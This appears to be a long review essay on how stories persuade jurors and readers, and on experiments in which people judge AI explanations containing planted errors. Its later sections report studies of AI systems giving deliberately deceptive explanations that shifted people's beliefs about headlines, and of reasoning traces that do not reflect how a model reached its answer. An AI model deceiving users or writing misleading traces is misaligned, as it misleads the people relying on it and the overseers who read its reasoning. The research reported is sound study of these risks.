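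Thinking in stories can also lead jurors to misapply the law. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe mock jurors who had to apply a rule that someone claiming self-defence must first "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Many imagined what the defendant could have done before the fight and decided that he should never have been there. They concluded that he had lost his right to claim self-defence, which is not what the rule means.

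A juror's confidence in a story depends on three properties that Hastie and Pennington (1996) define in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. Coherence means that the story has no contradictions, has all its parts, including motives, and fits what the juror believes usually happens, so it is broader than the fit between claims. Uniqueness means that no other coherent story explains the same evidence.

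None of these properties measures how likely it is that everything in the story happened. When a juror supplies a motive, the story becomes more complete but no more likely to be true, as with the invasion of Poland in the forecasters' scenario.

Hastie and Pennington applied the model to the 1995 trial of O.J. Simpson, the former American football star accused of murdering his ex-wife and her friend. The prosecution told one story with a tight timeline, in which Simpson left his houseguest at 9:36 p.m., committed the murders soon after 10:15 and was home by 10:54. The defence told several stories, including one in which a racist detective planted Simpson's blood. This accounted for DNA evidence that a simple alibi would have left unexplained. Hastie and Pennington suggest that African American jurors found this story more plausible because they knew of more cases of police misconduct.

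The prosecution also committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation. This helped the defence, which found many small inconsistencies between the technicians' descriptions of their work. Detail may therefore make a story more convincing at first, but lose that advantage when someone checks it.

Hastie and Pennington say their model would have predicted the acquittal if they had known enough about the jurors. But they analysed the trial afterwards, and a theory in which each juror's experience determines what is plausible could also have explained a conviction, so experiments are a better test of it.

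### The same evidence in a different order

In an early experiment, people read 119 statements based on the real trial of a man called Johnson, who had killed a man called Caldwell. They chose a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. According to OnFiction, a blog about the psychology of fiction, those who voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's story. They also falsely remembered reading more statements that followed from that story. Those who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

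This result doesn't show that the stories produced the verdicts, because people could have chosen a verdict first and then built a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie therefore ran another experiment, first reported in 1987, in which they made one story easier to build than the other. They had 130 students listen to a recording of 50 prosecution statements followed by 50 defence statements. Each side's statements came either in the order in which the events had happened (story order) or in the order in which witnesses had described them at the trial (witness order). The students then chose between murder and not guilty by reason of self-defence:

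| Prosecution's evidence | Defence's evidence | Students who chose "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The first and last groups heard the same hundred statements, yet their conviction rates differed by 47 percentage points. Each side got more verdicts in its favor when its evidence came in story order, and students also rated its case as stronger. Each group had only about 30 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain and the two middle rows are too close to tell apart.

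One result fits the theory less well. Students who heard two well-ordered stories were more confident in their verdicts than students who heard one or none. If confidence depends on uniqueness, they should have been less confident. Pennington and Hastie admit that they had not predicted this. Perhaps these students felt sure because they understood both sides, even though they split almost evenly on the verdict.

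The consultant could use the same technique on the town. The paper could begin with the sensor calibration, then give the repair prices and the weather data. Or it could describe how the council switched to a harsher road salt, how the salt attacked the steel, and how the sensors then detected the damage. The second version has no better evidence, but a resident would find it much easier to follow.

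### Witnesses, chains of inference and probabilities

In the first of three experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easy the stories were to build. This affected the verdicts although people in every group remembered the evidence equally well, which suggests that people don't favour a well-ordered story only because they remember more of it. It also affected how much weight they gave to evidence about whether a witness was credible. The effect of a fact that casts doubt on a witness therefore depends partly on how the rest of the evidence is organised.

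Hastie and Pennington conclude from their research as a whole that a story's consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and the strength of the chains of inference. They advise judges to emphasise credibility and inference when instructing jurors. When they watched four judges consider two of the same cases, the judges spent much more time than jurors on credibility and on the links between evidence and conclusion. Legal training may therefore help, though four judges are too few to establish that.

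Suppose the only evidence that the council switched to a harsher salt is a retired lorry driver's memory. A resident who asks only whether the salt would explain the rust may never ask how reliable that memory is.

Other research on mock jurors supports this worry. Jurors convicted less often when they were told to require stronger proof, as they should. But when the researchers kept the facts the same and changed only the stated probabilities, even very large changes did not affect the conviction rate. The jurors seem to have responded to what the evidence was about and ignored how reliable it was.

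### Judging after each item or at the end

In the other two experiments from 1992, the story model described people who gave one judgment at the end of the case. People who gave a new judgment after each block of evidence instead moved their current opinion part of the way towards whatever the new evidence suggested.

That method favours the last speaker. Suppose someone starts at 50 on a scale of guilt from 0 to 100 and moves 30% of the way towards each new item. An incriminating item at 90 moves them up to 62, and an exonerating item at 10 then moves them down to 46. In the opposite order, the same items move them down to 38 and then up to 54.

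Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, found this pattern with 159 people and a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Those who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who judged only after each set of four showed no reliable difference. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once. Their averages, 61% and 55%, did not reliably differ either.

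Participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. Qiao and Lagnado used these estimates to calculate the probability of guilt each person should have given. People who judged piece by piece came close to the calculated figures. Those who read the defence's evidence last and all at once went too far towards innocence. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 50%, when their own estimates implied 63%. The second experiment found a similar gap, with 55% given and 70% implied.

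People who judge a whole set at once may forget or play down items that don't fit their story, as Pennington and Hastie expect. Participants may also have struggled to estimate how likely four pieces of evidence were when taken together, which would make the calculated figures unreliable. Judging piece by piece has a problem too, because only that method gave the last speaker an advantage. By the rules of probability, the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the final belief. Participants who judged piece by piece must therefore either have rated the evidence differently depending on when they read it, or have departed from the rules by small amounts that added up.

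The first speaker might also have an advantage, if people form a story early and interpret later evidence to fit it. In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) explain that people tend to make conflicting evidence fit together, which could favour either early or late evidence. They tested this in two experiments with 221 and 332 people in *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (Engel, Timme and Glöckner, 2020). They predicted that early evidence would have more influence on people who said halfway through which way they were leaning.

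Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* describes a study in which people read about a company that accused an employee of stealing from its safe. Few people knew the access code, and a confident witness had seen him at the scene. But someone else had seen him soon afterwards somewhere hard to reach in that time. People who had read only the incriminating half leaned strongly towards guilt. After reading everything, 32% of those who began with the incriminating evidence convicted him, compared with 40% of those who read a balanced mixture throughout. The later evidence had slightly more influence than the earlier evidence, and stating a leaning did not change this.

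Coherence shifts were about the same size whichever side went first, so people still made the evidence fit their verdict, but they didn't commit to the first story they heard. This doesn't contradict Pennington and Hastie's result, because they scrambled the events within each side's case rather than changing the order of the sides.

In the bridge example, this suggests that a persuasive opening page won't settle the resident's opinion if she then reads good evidence against it. But all the evidence in these cases bore fairly directly on guilt, so the experiments don't show whether judging after every step would help her with a series argument.

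### Hearing only one side

Nobody replies to the consultant's paper, which gives it another advantage over a prosecutor's speech. In 1996, Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky gave people the facts of legal disputes and the arguments of one side or both, then asked them to predict how a jury would decide. People who had heard one side favoured it, even though they knew the other side's arguments were missing. They were also more confident than people who had heard both sides, and generally less accurate. Prompting them to think about the other side reduced the bias but did not remove it.

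The story model can explain their confidence, because a reader who hears only one side has no rival story to compare it with and few facts that it leaves unexplained. The resident may know that the consultant left out the case for repair, but still lack an alternative story in which the steel is sound and the old sensors have drifted.

A weak counter-story may be no better than none. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) describes experiments in which the defence offered either a weak story or no story. Conviction rates were 48% to 54% with the weak story and 42% to 45% without one. The difference was not statistically reliable, so the safest reading is that the weak story didn't help. If a weak story does hurt the defence, jurors may have a good reason for reacting that way. They can expect defence lawyers to tell the best story they have, so a weak one suggests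 that there is no better one, while silence leaves that possibility open.

Hastie also reports that 75% of mock jurors convicted when the prosecution's story appeared in an opening statement, compared with 40% when the defence's story did. The published statistics fit two groups of only about 20 people each. No group went without an opening story, so the result can't show whether one side gained from its opening or both did.

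### Readers who are absorbed in a story

Jurors know they have to reach a decision, whereas people who read a story for pleasure have no such task and may not notice that the story implies anything about the real world. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) studied how absorption in a story, which they call transportation, affects readers' beliefs. They measured transportation with 15 questions, such as whether the reader's mind had wandered and whether the events were easy to picture.

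In their first three experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", the true story of a psychiatric patient who stabbed a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs that fitted it better, such as the belief that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. The differences were modest, roughly 3 to 8 points on a 120-point scale for that belief.

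In a separate study of 50 students, beliefs measured weeks earlier did not predict who became absorbed. This is evidence against the possibility that the story was more gripping to people who already feared psychiatric patients. In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock used another story and changed how absorbed the 258 participants became by varying their reading instructions. Instructions that lowered absorption, to an average score of 59 instead of 64 on a scale from 15 to 105, weakened the story's effect on beliefs.

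The second experiment tested whether absorbed readers are less critical. After answering the other questions, 69 students went back through the story and circled any "false notes", passages that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 on average, and the less absorbed half circled 10.5.

This experiment does not establish that absorption hides errors, because the story was true and the researchers had not planted any errors in it. Someone who circled ten passages may have been too suspicious. The cause could also run the other way, because a reader who notices an odd detail may stop being absorbed. Green and Brock tried to reduce absorption by asking some students to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old. The instruction had no reliable effect, and several students said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten to look.

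Green and Brock think absorbed readers do something other than weigh arguments. When they asked students to list their thoughts, they got responses such as "Horrifying", which they could not classify as agreement or disagreement with any claim. A reader imagining the scene may never put the claim about psychiatric patients into words, and so have no statement to object to.

Some students read the story labelled as a newspaper report, and others read it labelled as a short story from a fiction magazine. Overall, the label affected neither how absorbed they were nor what they believed. However, about a third of the students in each of the first two experiments did not remember the label correctly. Among those who did, the fiction group in the first experiment thought violence was more common than the newspaper group did. In the second, the newspaper group agreed more with the story on two other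 measures. The label may sometimes matter, but it had no consistent effect in these experiments.

One murder, real or invented, is very weak evidence about how often murders happen, so readers of the newspaper version had little more reason to change their minds than readers of the fictional one. A novel can still be a reasonable basis for other beliefs, since a novelist may describe prisons or hospitals accurately.

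### A story exposed as false

In 1980, *The Washington Post* published Janet Cooke's article about Jimmy, an eight-year-old heroin addict. It won a Pulitzer Prize, which Cooke had to give up when Jimmy turned out not to exist. Psychologists later used the story in an experiment with 160 people. Some read it as fiction and the rest as fact. Afterward, one group learned that the story was inaccurate because of an accidental error, and another that the author had deliberately deceived them.

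In every group, readers' attitudes differed from those of people who had not read the story about Jimmy. This was true even of readers who learned of the deception, although they thought badly of the author. The passages they marked as false suggest that they tried to correct for the deception but failed.

A story may survive a retraction partly because it makes several claims at once. Someone who stops believing in Jimmy still has to work out which of their opinions came from reading about him. That is harder than correcting an argument with numbered steps, where a resident who finds out that the consultant invented a price can go back and cross out step 5.

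Keeping some of these beliefs may also be reasonable. One of the researchers' statements, that drug addiction among children is an important problem, can be true even if Jimmy never existed. A false story might remind people of things they already had good reason to believe. The story also had no detectable effect on broader opinions, such as whether drugs should be legal. A stricter test would use a belief supported only by the false story.

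### When a correction leaves a gap

In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the toxic fumes. Many still mentioned the paint or the gas, even though they remembered the correction.

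The correction had removed the cause of the fire without supplying another. When the reports also mentioned evidence of arson, participants relied much less on the paint and gas. The story model predicts this, because a story with a missing cause is incomplete, and people may prefer a discredited cause to none. Psychologists call the lasting effect of a retracted claim the continued influence effect.

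Some of this may be reasonable. Readers may distrust the correction because someone must have had a reason to report gas cylinders, and a warehouse owner would have a motive to deny storing them carelessly. If a reader thinks the correction is only 80% likely to be right, the cylinders remain a possible explanation. But a reader who fully accepts the correction has no good reason to blame the cylinders.

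The same thing could happen with the bridge. Suppose the council's records prove that it never changed its road salt. The resident accepts this, but the steel is still rusty, and the salt had explained why. She may still think of salt when she considers how fast the rust will spread. An engineer who wants to change her mind would do better to show her the blocked drain that has been soaking the beams.

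### Strong and weak arguments inside a story

Readers who are absorbed in a story still seem to judge its arguments. In 2018, Constanze Schreiner and colleagues gave people stories with either strong or weak arguments for a claim. Strong arguments were more persuasive, especially for people who already doubted the claim. In stories with a typical narrative structure, argument strength mattered most to the most absorbed readers. Absorbed readers pay close attention, so they may take in a good reason that a bored reader misses.

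A story can also make good evidence less persuasive. Krause and Rucker's *Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments that compared facts on their own with the same facts placed in a story. Weak facts were more persuasive in a story because readers had fewer objections to them, which is the common explanation for why stories persuade. Strong facts were less persuasive in a story, presumably because readers scrutinized them less and so did not notice how good they were.

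If the same holds for the bridge, the consultant should present a diver's measurement of badly rusted steel on its own and put the doubtful forecast in a story. But a resident who hears her engineer tell a story might wonder whether he has any measurements.

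## Experiments with AI explanations that contain planted errors

An AI model's explanation usually looks more like a list of numbered steps than a story, so readers can in principle check it line by line. To test whether they do, researchers have given people explanations in which they had planted errors, as well as explanations of answers that a model got wrong by itself. Readers noticed many of the errors but often overlooked a missing step.

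### Why a readable trace may not show how the model reached its answer

Many AI models write a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. Writing it tends to make their answers more accurate. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that the trace is a kind of working memory, although it reads like a record of how the model thought. A language model produces text in small pieces, and only the text written so far carries over from one piece to the next. They compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds. Each time, she can read the board and add one word. She will write whatever helps her continue, which may not be what an onlooker needs to know.

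Suppose she has to work out the sixth number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the results, so 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. The board would show the numbers but none of the multiplications. She could also add 10 to every number she writes and subtract it when she reads the number back. The board would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, which would mislead an onlooker, but she would still give the right answer.

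Models seem to do similar things. In some studies that Levy and colleagues review, a model's reasoning trace left out something that had affected its answer. In others, researchers trained models to write irrelevant traces, and the models still answered correctly.

A trace can still help a reader judge the conclusion. If its claims are all true and the conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true however the model reached it. But the trace is much weaker evidence of what the model did. For example, if an AI system had written the bridge paper, the resident could check the repair price herself, but a statement that the system had compared three builders' quotes would be poor evidence that it had.

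Users often don't see a model's reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead.

### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 American online workers each read one AI explanation. It discussed a picture and a short description of a social situation, and ended with a verdict on whether something was morally acceptable. The situations came from a dataset in which people had labelled each one as acceptable or not. Half the verdicts matched these labels and half contradicted them.

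An AI model wrote clean explanations, which the researchers checked. To make the flawed versions, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on, rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Two people then reviewed a sample of 120 flawed explanations and found the intended error in about 96% of them.

Participants first said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments, both on a scale from 1 to 7:

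| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers did react to flaws, especially to contradictions and invented details. But the averages combine verdicts that most people would accept with verdicts that most would reject. Park and colleagues also give the results separately:

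| Explanation | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

When the verdict was right, a contradiction lowered agreement by more than a point, but the average stayed on the agreeing side of the scale. This may be reasonable, because the participants could look at the picture and had moral views of their own, so they didn't need the explanation to accept the verdict. The resident is in a similar position if she has read the state inspector's report and then finds a mistake in the consultant's paper.

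People also reported more errors when they were given a wrong verdict, even if the explanation was clean. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants took their disagreement with the verdict as a sign that the reasoning was faulty. This inference can be sound, although it looks like the coherence shifts in the libel case, where students' opinions of the arguments moved towards their verdicts. If a conclusion is false, the argument for it must contain a false claim or a gap, so an explanation that leads to a wrong verdict can't be entirely clean. The 4% for clean explanations with right verdicts is therefore a better measure of false alarms than the overall 16%.

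### Readers who reported the flaw and readers who didn't

Among people who read a flawed explanation, those who reported an error agreed with the verdict less (3.30 on average) than those who didn't (4.08). Those who reported no error agreed almost as much as people who had read explanations without planted errors. Noticing the flaw may not account for all of the 0.8-point difference between those who reported an error and those who didn't.

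However, the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed an error. People who disliked the verdict may have searched the reasoning for mistakes, and people who were suspicious of AI may have reported an error and disagreed only because of that suspicion.

The mixture of right and wrong verdicts matters even more. Suppose that among people who saw the same verdict and the same kind of flaw, those who reported an error agreed exactly as much as those who didn't. If these groups were about equal in size, average agreement would still be roughly 3.33 among people who reported an error and 4.03 among those who didn't, which accounts for nearly the whole difference. This happens because people reported errors most often in the groups where agreement was low anyway.

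Comparing clean and flawed explanations with the same verdict gives better evidence that flaws lower agreement, because participants did not choose which kind they read. However, each situation appeared with only one kind of explanation, so differences between the situations could also have affected agreement. With 400 situations, these differences should mostly average out.

### The step that nobody misses

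Most readers did not report the missing steps. About 28% of people who read an explanation with a missing step reported no error and rated their agreement or trust at least 5 out of 7. The figure was 15% for contradictions and 13% for invented details. Unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, a missing step isn't on the page, so a reader can notice it only by working out what the argument needs. The resident failed to do this when she never thought of closing the bridge.

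Supplying a missing step is often harmless. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have thought the deleted sentence too obvious to state. It came from an explanation that the researchers had checked, so a reader who filled the gap was probably adding something true. The experiment therefore shows that people overlook gaps, but not that the gaps misled them. A stricter test would leave out a false step, such as an assumption that the town has no other way across the river, and see whether readers accept the conclusion more often than when the step is stated.

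Missing steps may also be the most common flaw in ordinary AI explanations. Park and colleagues had six models explain 200 situations, with no errors planted in the explanations, and an AI judge found more missing steps than contradictions or invented details. It is much less certain how common these flaws are. In a smaller check, the judge reported errors in 23% of one model's explanations, but many of these may have been false alarms, because with the same instructions it had also reported errors in 20% of the clean explanations.

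### Confident wording

The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Some had hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", some were neutral, and others had phrases such as "without doubt". Readers reported an error in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Agreement (3.70, 3.85 and 3.78) and trust hardly changed.

These percentages seem to include the clean explanations, because readers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones overall. Part of the drop could therefore reflect fewer false alarms, which would not be a problem. However, Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for missing steps. The drop from neutral to confident wording is also too small for the study to measure very precisely.

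If confident wording makes errors harder to notice, one would expect it to raise agreement too, but it did not. The effect on agreement may have been too small to detect. If seven readers in a hundred stop noticing an error and each then rates their agreement one point higher, the average rises by only 0.07 points.

### AI models as checkers

When readers overlook a missing step, another AI model may overlook it too. Park and colleagues gave the same explanations and pictures to six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open-weight models. Depending on the model, they found 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details, but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps.

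Repeating the question did not reliably reveal missing steps. The researchers asked it five times for each of 50 explanations of each kind. Every attempt caught the contradictions, and 96% caught the invented details. Only 28% found the missing step, and for more than half of the explanations with a missing step, no attempt found it.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference:

| Instructions to the checker | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | False alarms on clean explanations |
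|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Look for three kinds of error, with definitions | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also check for a missing premise that the verdict needs | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the errors more than doubled the share of missing steps that the checker found, with no increase in false alarms. The human readers were asked only the first, general question, so definitions might have helped them too. The last row shows the drawback of pressing the checker further. Almost any everyday argument leaves something unsaid, so a checker that looks hard for gaps will find them in good arguments too.

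The percentages may slightly overstate how well the checkers detect errors. While preparing the explanations, the researchers used an AI judge to confirm that each planted error was present, and rewrote any explanation that failed this check. Errors that an AI model couldn't recognise were therefore less likely to reach the test. Newer models may do better than these six, though.

### False labels and false explanations

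Park's experiment asked people about moral questions on which they already had opinions, but news headlines are harder to judge without outside information. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed headlines to 589 Americans and collected 11,780 ratings. Participants rated how true each headline was, saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. The feedback was honest about half the time and otherwise labeled a true headline false or a false one true.

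Some participants saw only the label "true" or "false", and others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, which runs abortion clinics, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". According to the deceptive explanation, the headline was true because the organisation was launching a national bus tour for an abortion campaign.

The regression results imply these average ratings after the feedback, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true):

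| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The deceptive label caused most of the shift in participants' beliefs. Adding an explanation moved the average by another quarter of a point in each case, which was enough for participants to believe the false headlines slightly more than the true ones.

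Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may be because ratings had more room to move in the deceptive direction, not because the deceptive explanations were more persuasive. Someone who already thinks a false headline is false can lower their rating only a little after reading an honest explanation, but can raise it a lot after reading a deceptive one. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

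In their earlier experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) measured how accurately 128 people judged 14 headlines. Honest explanations raised accuracy from 53% to 84% for true headlines and from 63% to 79% for false ones. Deceptive explanations lowered it to 42% and 26%. Deceptive explanations had the larger effect on false headlines, which people were better at recognising to begin with, and honest explanations had the larger effect on true ones. This suggests that the effect depends partly on how far accuracy can rise or fall from its starting point. Averaged over both kinds of headline, each type of explanation moved accuracy by about 24 points, which fits the more modest claim in the title. The experiment had no group that saw only labels, so it could not show what the explanations added.

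Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, report results for another 610 people who rated trivia instead of headlines. Deceptive labels had a strong effect, and the researchers could not reliably detect any additional effect from explanations. People may defer to an AI system on trivia. One of the printed examples also raises a doubt about the materials, because its labels are reversed. It labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and the correct explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.

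### When the explanation doesn't support the label

Some of the deceptive explanations for headlines were logically invalid. One said that a headline about the television channel Newsmax planning to expand was true because Newsmax supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both facts could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand.

People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. Danry and colleagues report an effect of 0.35 points, but that figure is relative to the effect of invalidity in honest explanations. Their regression results imply that making a deceptive explanation invalid lowered belief by about 0.23 points, nearly as much as having an explanation had raised it. For true headlines, invalid explanations worked as well as valid ones.

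So readers sometimes respond to a gap between the reasons and the conclusion without being asked to look for one. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiment used only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation. The result for false headlines therefore depends on a few invalid explanations, which may have been less convincing for other reasons, such as being irrelevant.

Being careful or well informed did not clearly protect people. Those who scored higher on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers were not reliably less affected by the deceptive feedback. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation, though they rated their own knowledge and may have overestimated it.

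### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A persuasive explanation is useful if it persuades people mainly when the answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested this with hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but seldom solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from an AI model, four right and four wrong because of the model's own errors, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

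There were five groups of 25 people:

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided explanations, which argue for and against an answer, help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw a trace accepted more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. They judged answers correctly 60% of the time, the same as people who saw two-sided explanations. The main difference between these two groups was that people who saw two-sided explanations were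 more cautious, accepting fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones.

The one-sided argument fits the researchers' warning better, because people who saw it accepted more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. But each percentage for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce differences of four or seven points. The safer conclusion is that none of the explanations helped very much. People who saw a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

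Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the traces helpful least often (57% of the time) and the one-sided arguments most often (83%), although a different AI model had written those arguments after the AI had answered. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). A trace that a reader can't make sense of may therefore be a useful warning. A clear trace seems to be less informative than readers think, much as Nguyen warned about the feeling of clarity.

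In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied easier decisions with 320 people. Participants read facts about a student or a worker and predicted whether the student would pass a course or the worker would earn more than a certain amount. They saw an AI prediction either alone or with an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The AI's predictions were right about 70% of the time.

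Accuracy did not reliably differ between the groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, whether its predictions were right or wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and did not make them follow the AI any more often than neutral ones did. Some used exaggerated or manipulative wording, which readers may have noticed and distrusted.

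Participants found out after every decision whether they had been right, but they still did not learn to use the explanations to spot the AI's mistakes. Perhaps they could learn little from the explanations, because whether a student passes depends on many things that no explanation could contain. A reader of the consultant's paper, by contrast, can find an error by checking the sensor records or asking for a second price.

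### Wrong conclusions after sound steps

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge AI answers to 15 questions adapted from a standard test of critical thinking. In seven of the answers, the researchers planted an error by changing only the final conclusion and leaving the steps before it intact.

One might expect this to be the easiest error to catch, since the conclusion conflicts with everything before it. Yet participants often accepted the wrong answers, depending on length:

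| Length of the AI answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers give readers enough detail to check without overwhelming them. But there were only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length, so one unusually easy question could produce the peak at medium length. The result is some evidence against the idea that longer explanations always seem better, but the longest answer had just 150 words, so we can infer little from it about traces that run to several pages.

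Some participants noticed the problem. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others may have read the steps and accepted the conclusion because the steps seemed sensible. Or they may have trusted the conclusion and skimmed the steps, which would also explain why they missed the switch.

### Arguing for what people already believe

A reason can also lower belief in the conclusion it is meant to support. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated how plausible an answer to an everyday question was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and one answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o had written one argument for each answer and one against it. Its argument against the bedroom was that people often share a bedroom.

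The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of 200 answers, and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people had seen no arguments. These are the averages over their two sets of questions:

| Arguments shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 |

Arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible and correct answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious implies that it is open to question. If the consultant spent a page defending the claim that bridges need to hold up traffic, the resident might begin to doubt it. However, different people rated the answers without arguments, so some of the drop may reflect a difference between the two groups.

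When the researchers gave the same task to 17 AI models, arguments for correct answers raised the models' average ratings. A developer who tests explanations only on AI models could therefore miss this effect on people.

The arguments contained no new facts about the situation, so a drop of more than a point for correct answers looks too large. But the arguments could remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Someone who had pictured a bedroom of her own might sensibly lower her rating after remembering that many people share one. The experiment can't distinguish this sensible correction from giving an unlikely possibility too much weight because someone has just described it.

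### Doubt and belief in the same person

Only Park and colleagues asked the same people both whether the reasoning contained an error and how much they agreed with the conclusion. The question about errors covered the whole explanation, so a reader who answered yes may not have had the planted error in mind. They also asked it only once, after participants had read everything. A reader who doubted the second sentence but felt reassured by the last would have answered no, just like someone who never had a doubt.

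Danry and colleagues measured participants' belief in each headline before and after the feedback, but did not ask them about the claims in the explanations. Instead, they had GPT-4 split each explanation into claims and estimate how likely someone would be to believe each one. Those estimates may be a fair guide to what people in general find plausible, but they can't show whether a particular participant doubted that Newsmax had hired the campaign manager and still came to believe that it planned to expand.

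The other experiments recorded whether people accepted an answer, followed a prediction or found a statement plausible, without asking how likely they thought each supporting claim was to be true. The comment about a "switch at the end" comes closest to showing what a reader thought of the steps separately from the conclusion, but Friedman and colleagues had not yet analysed such comments systematically.

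## Trials of AI systems arguing with people

In the planted-error studies, people judged explanations that an AI model had already written. In other studies, AI systems argued with people in conversation, where they could answer objections and offer new evidence if the first piece failed to convince. In the largest of these trials, the systems were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were less often true.

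### Nineteen models and 707 political positions

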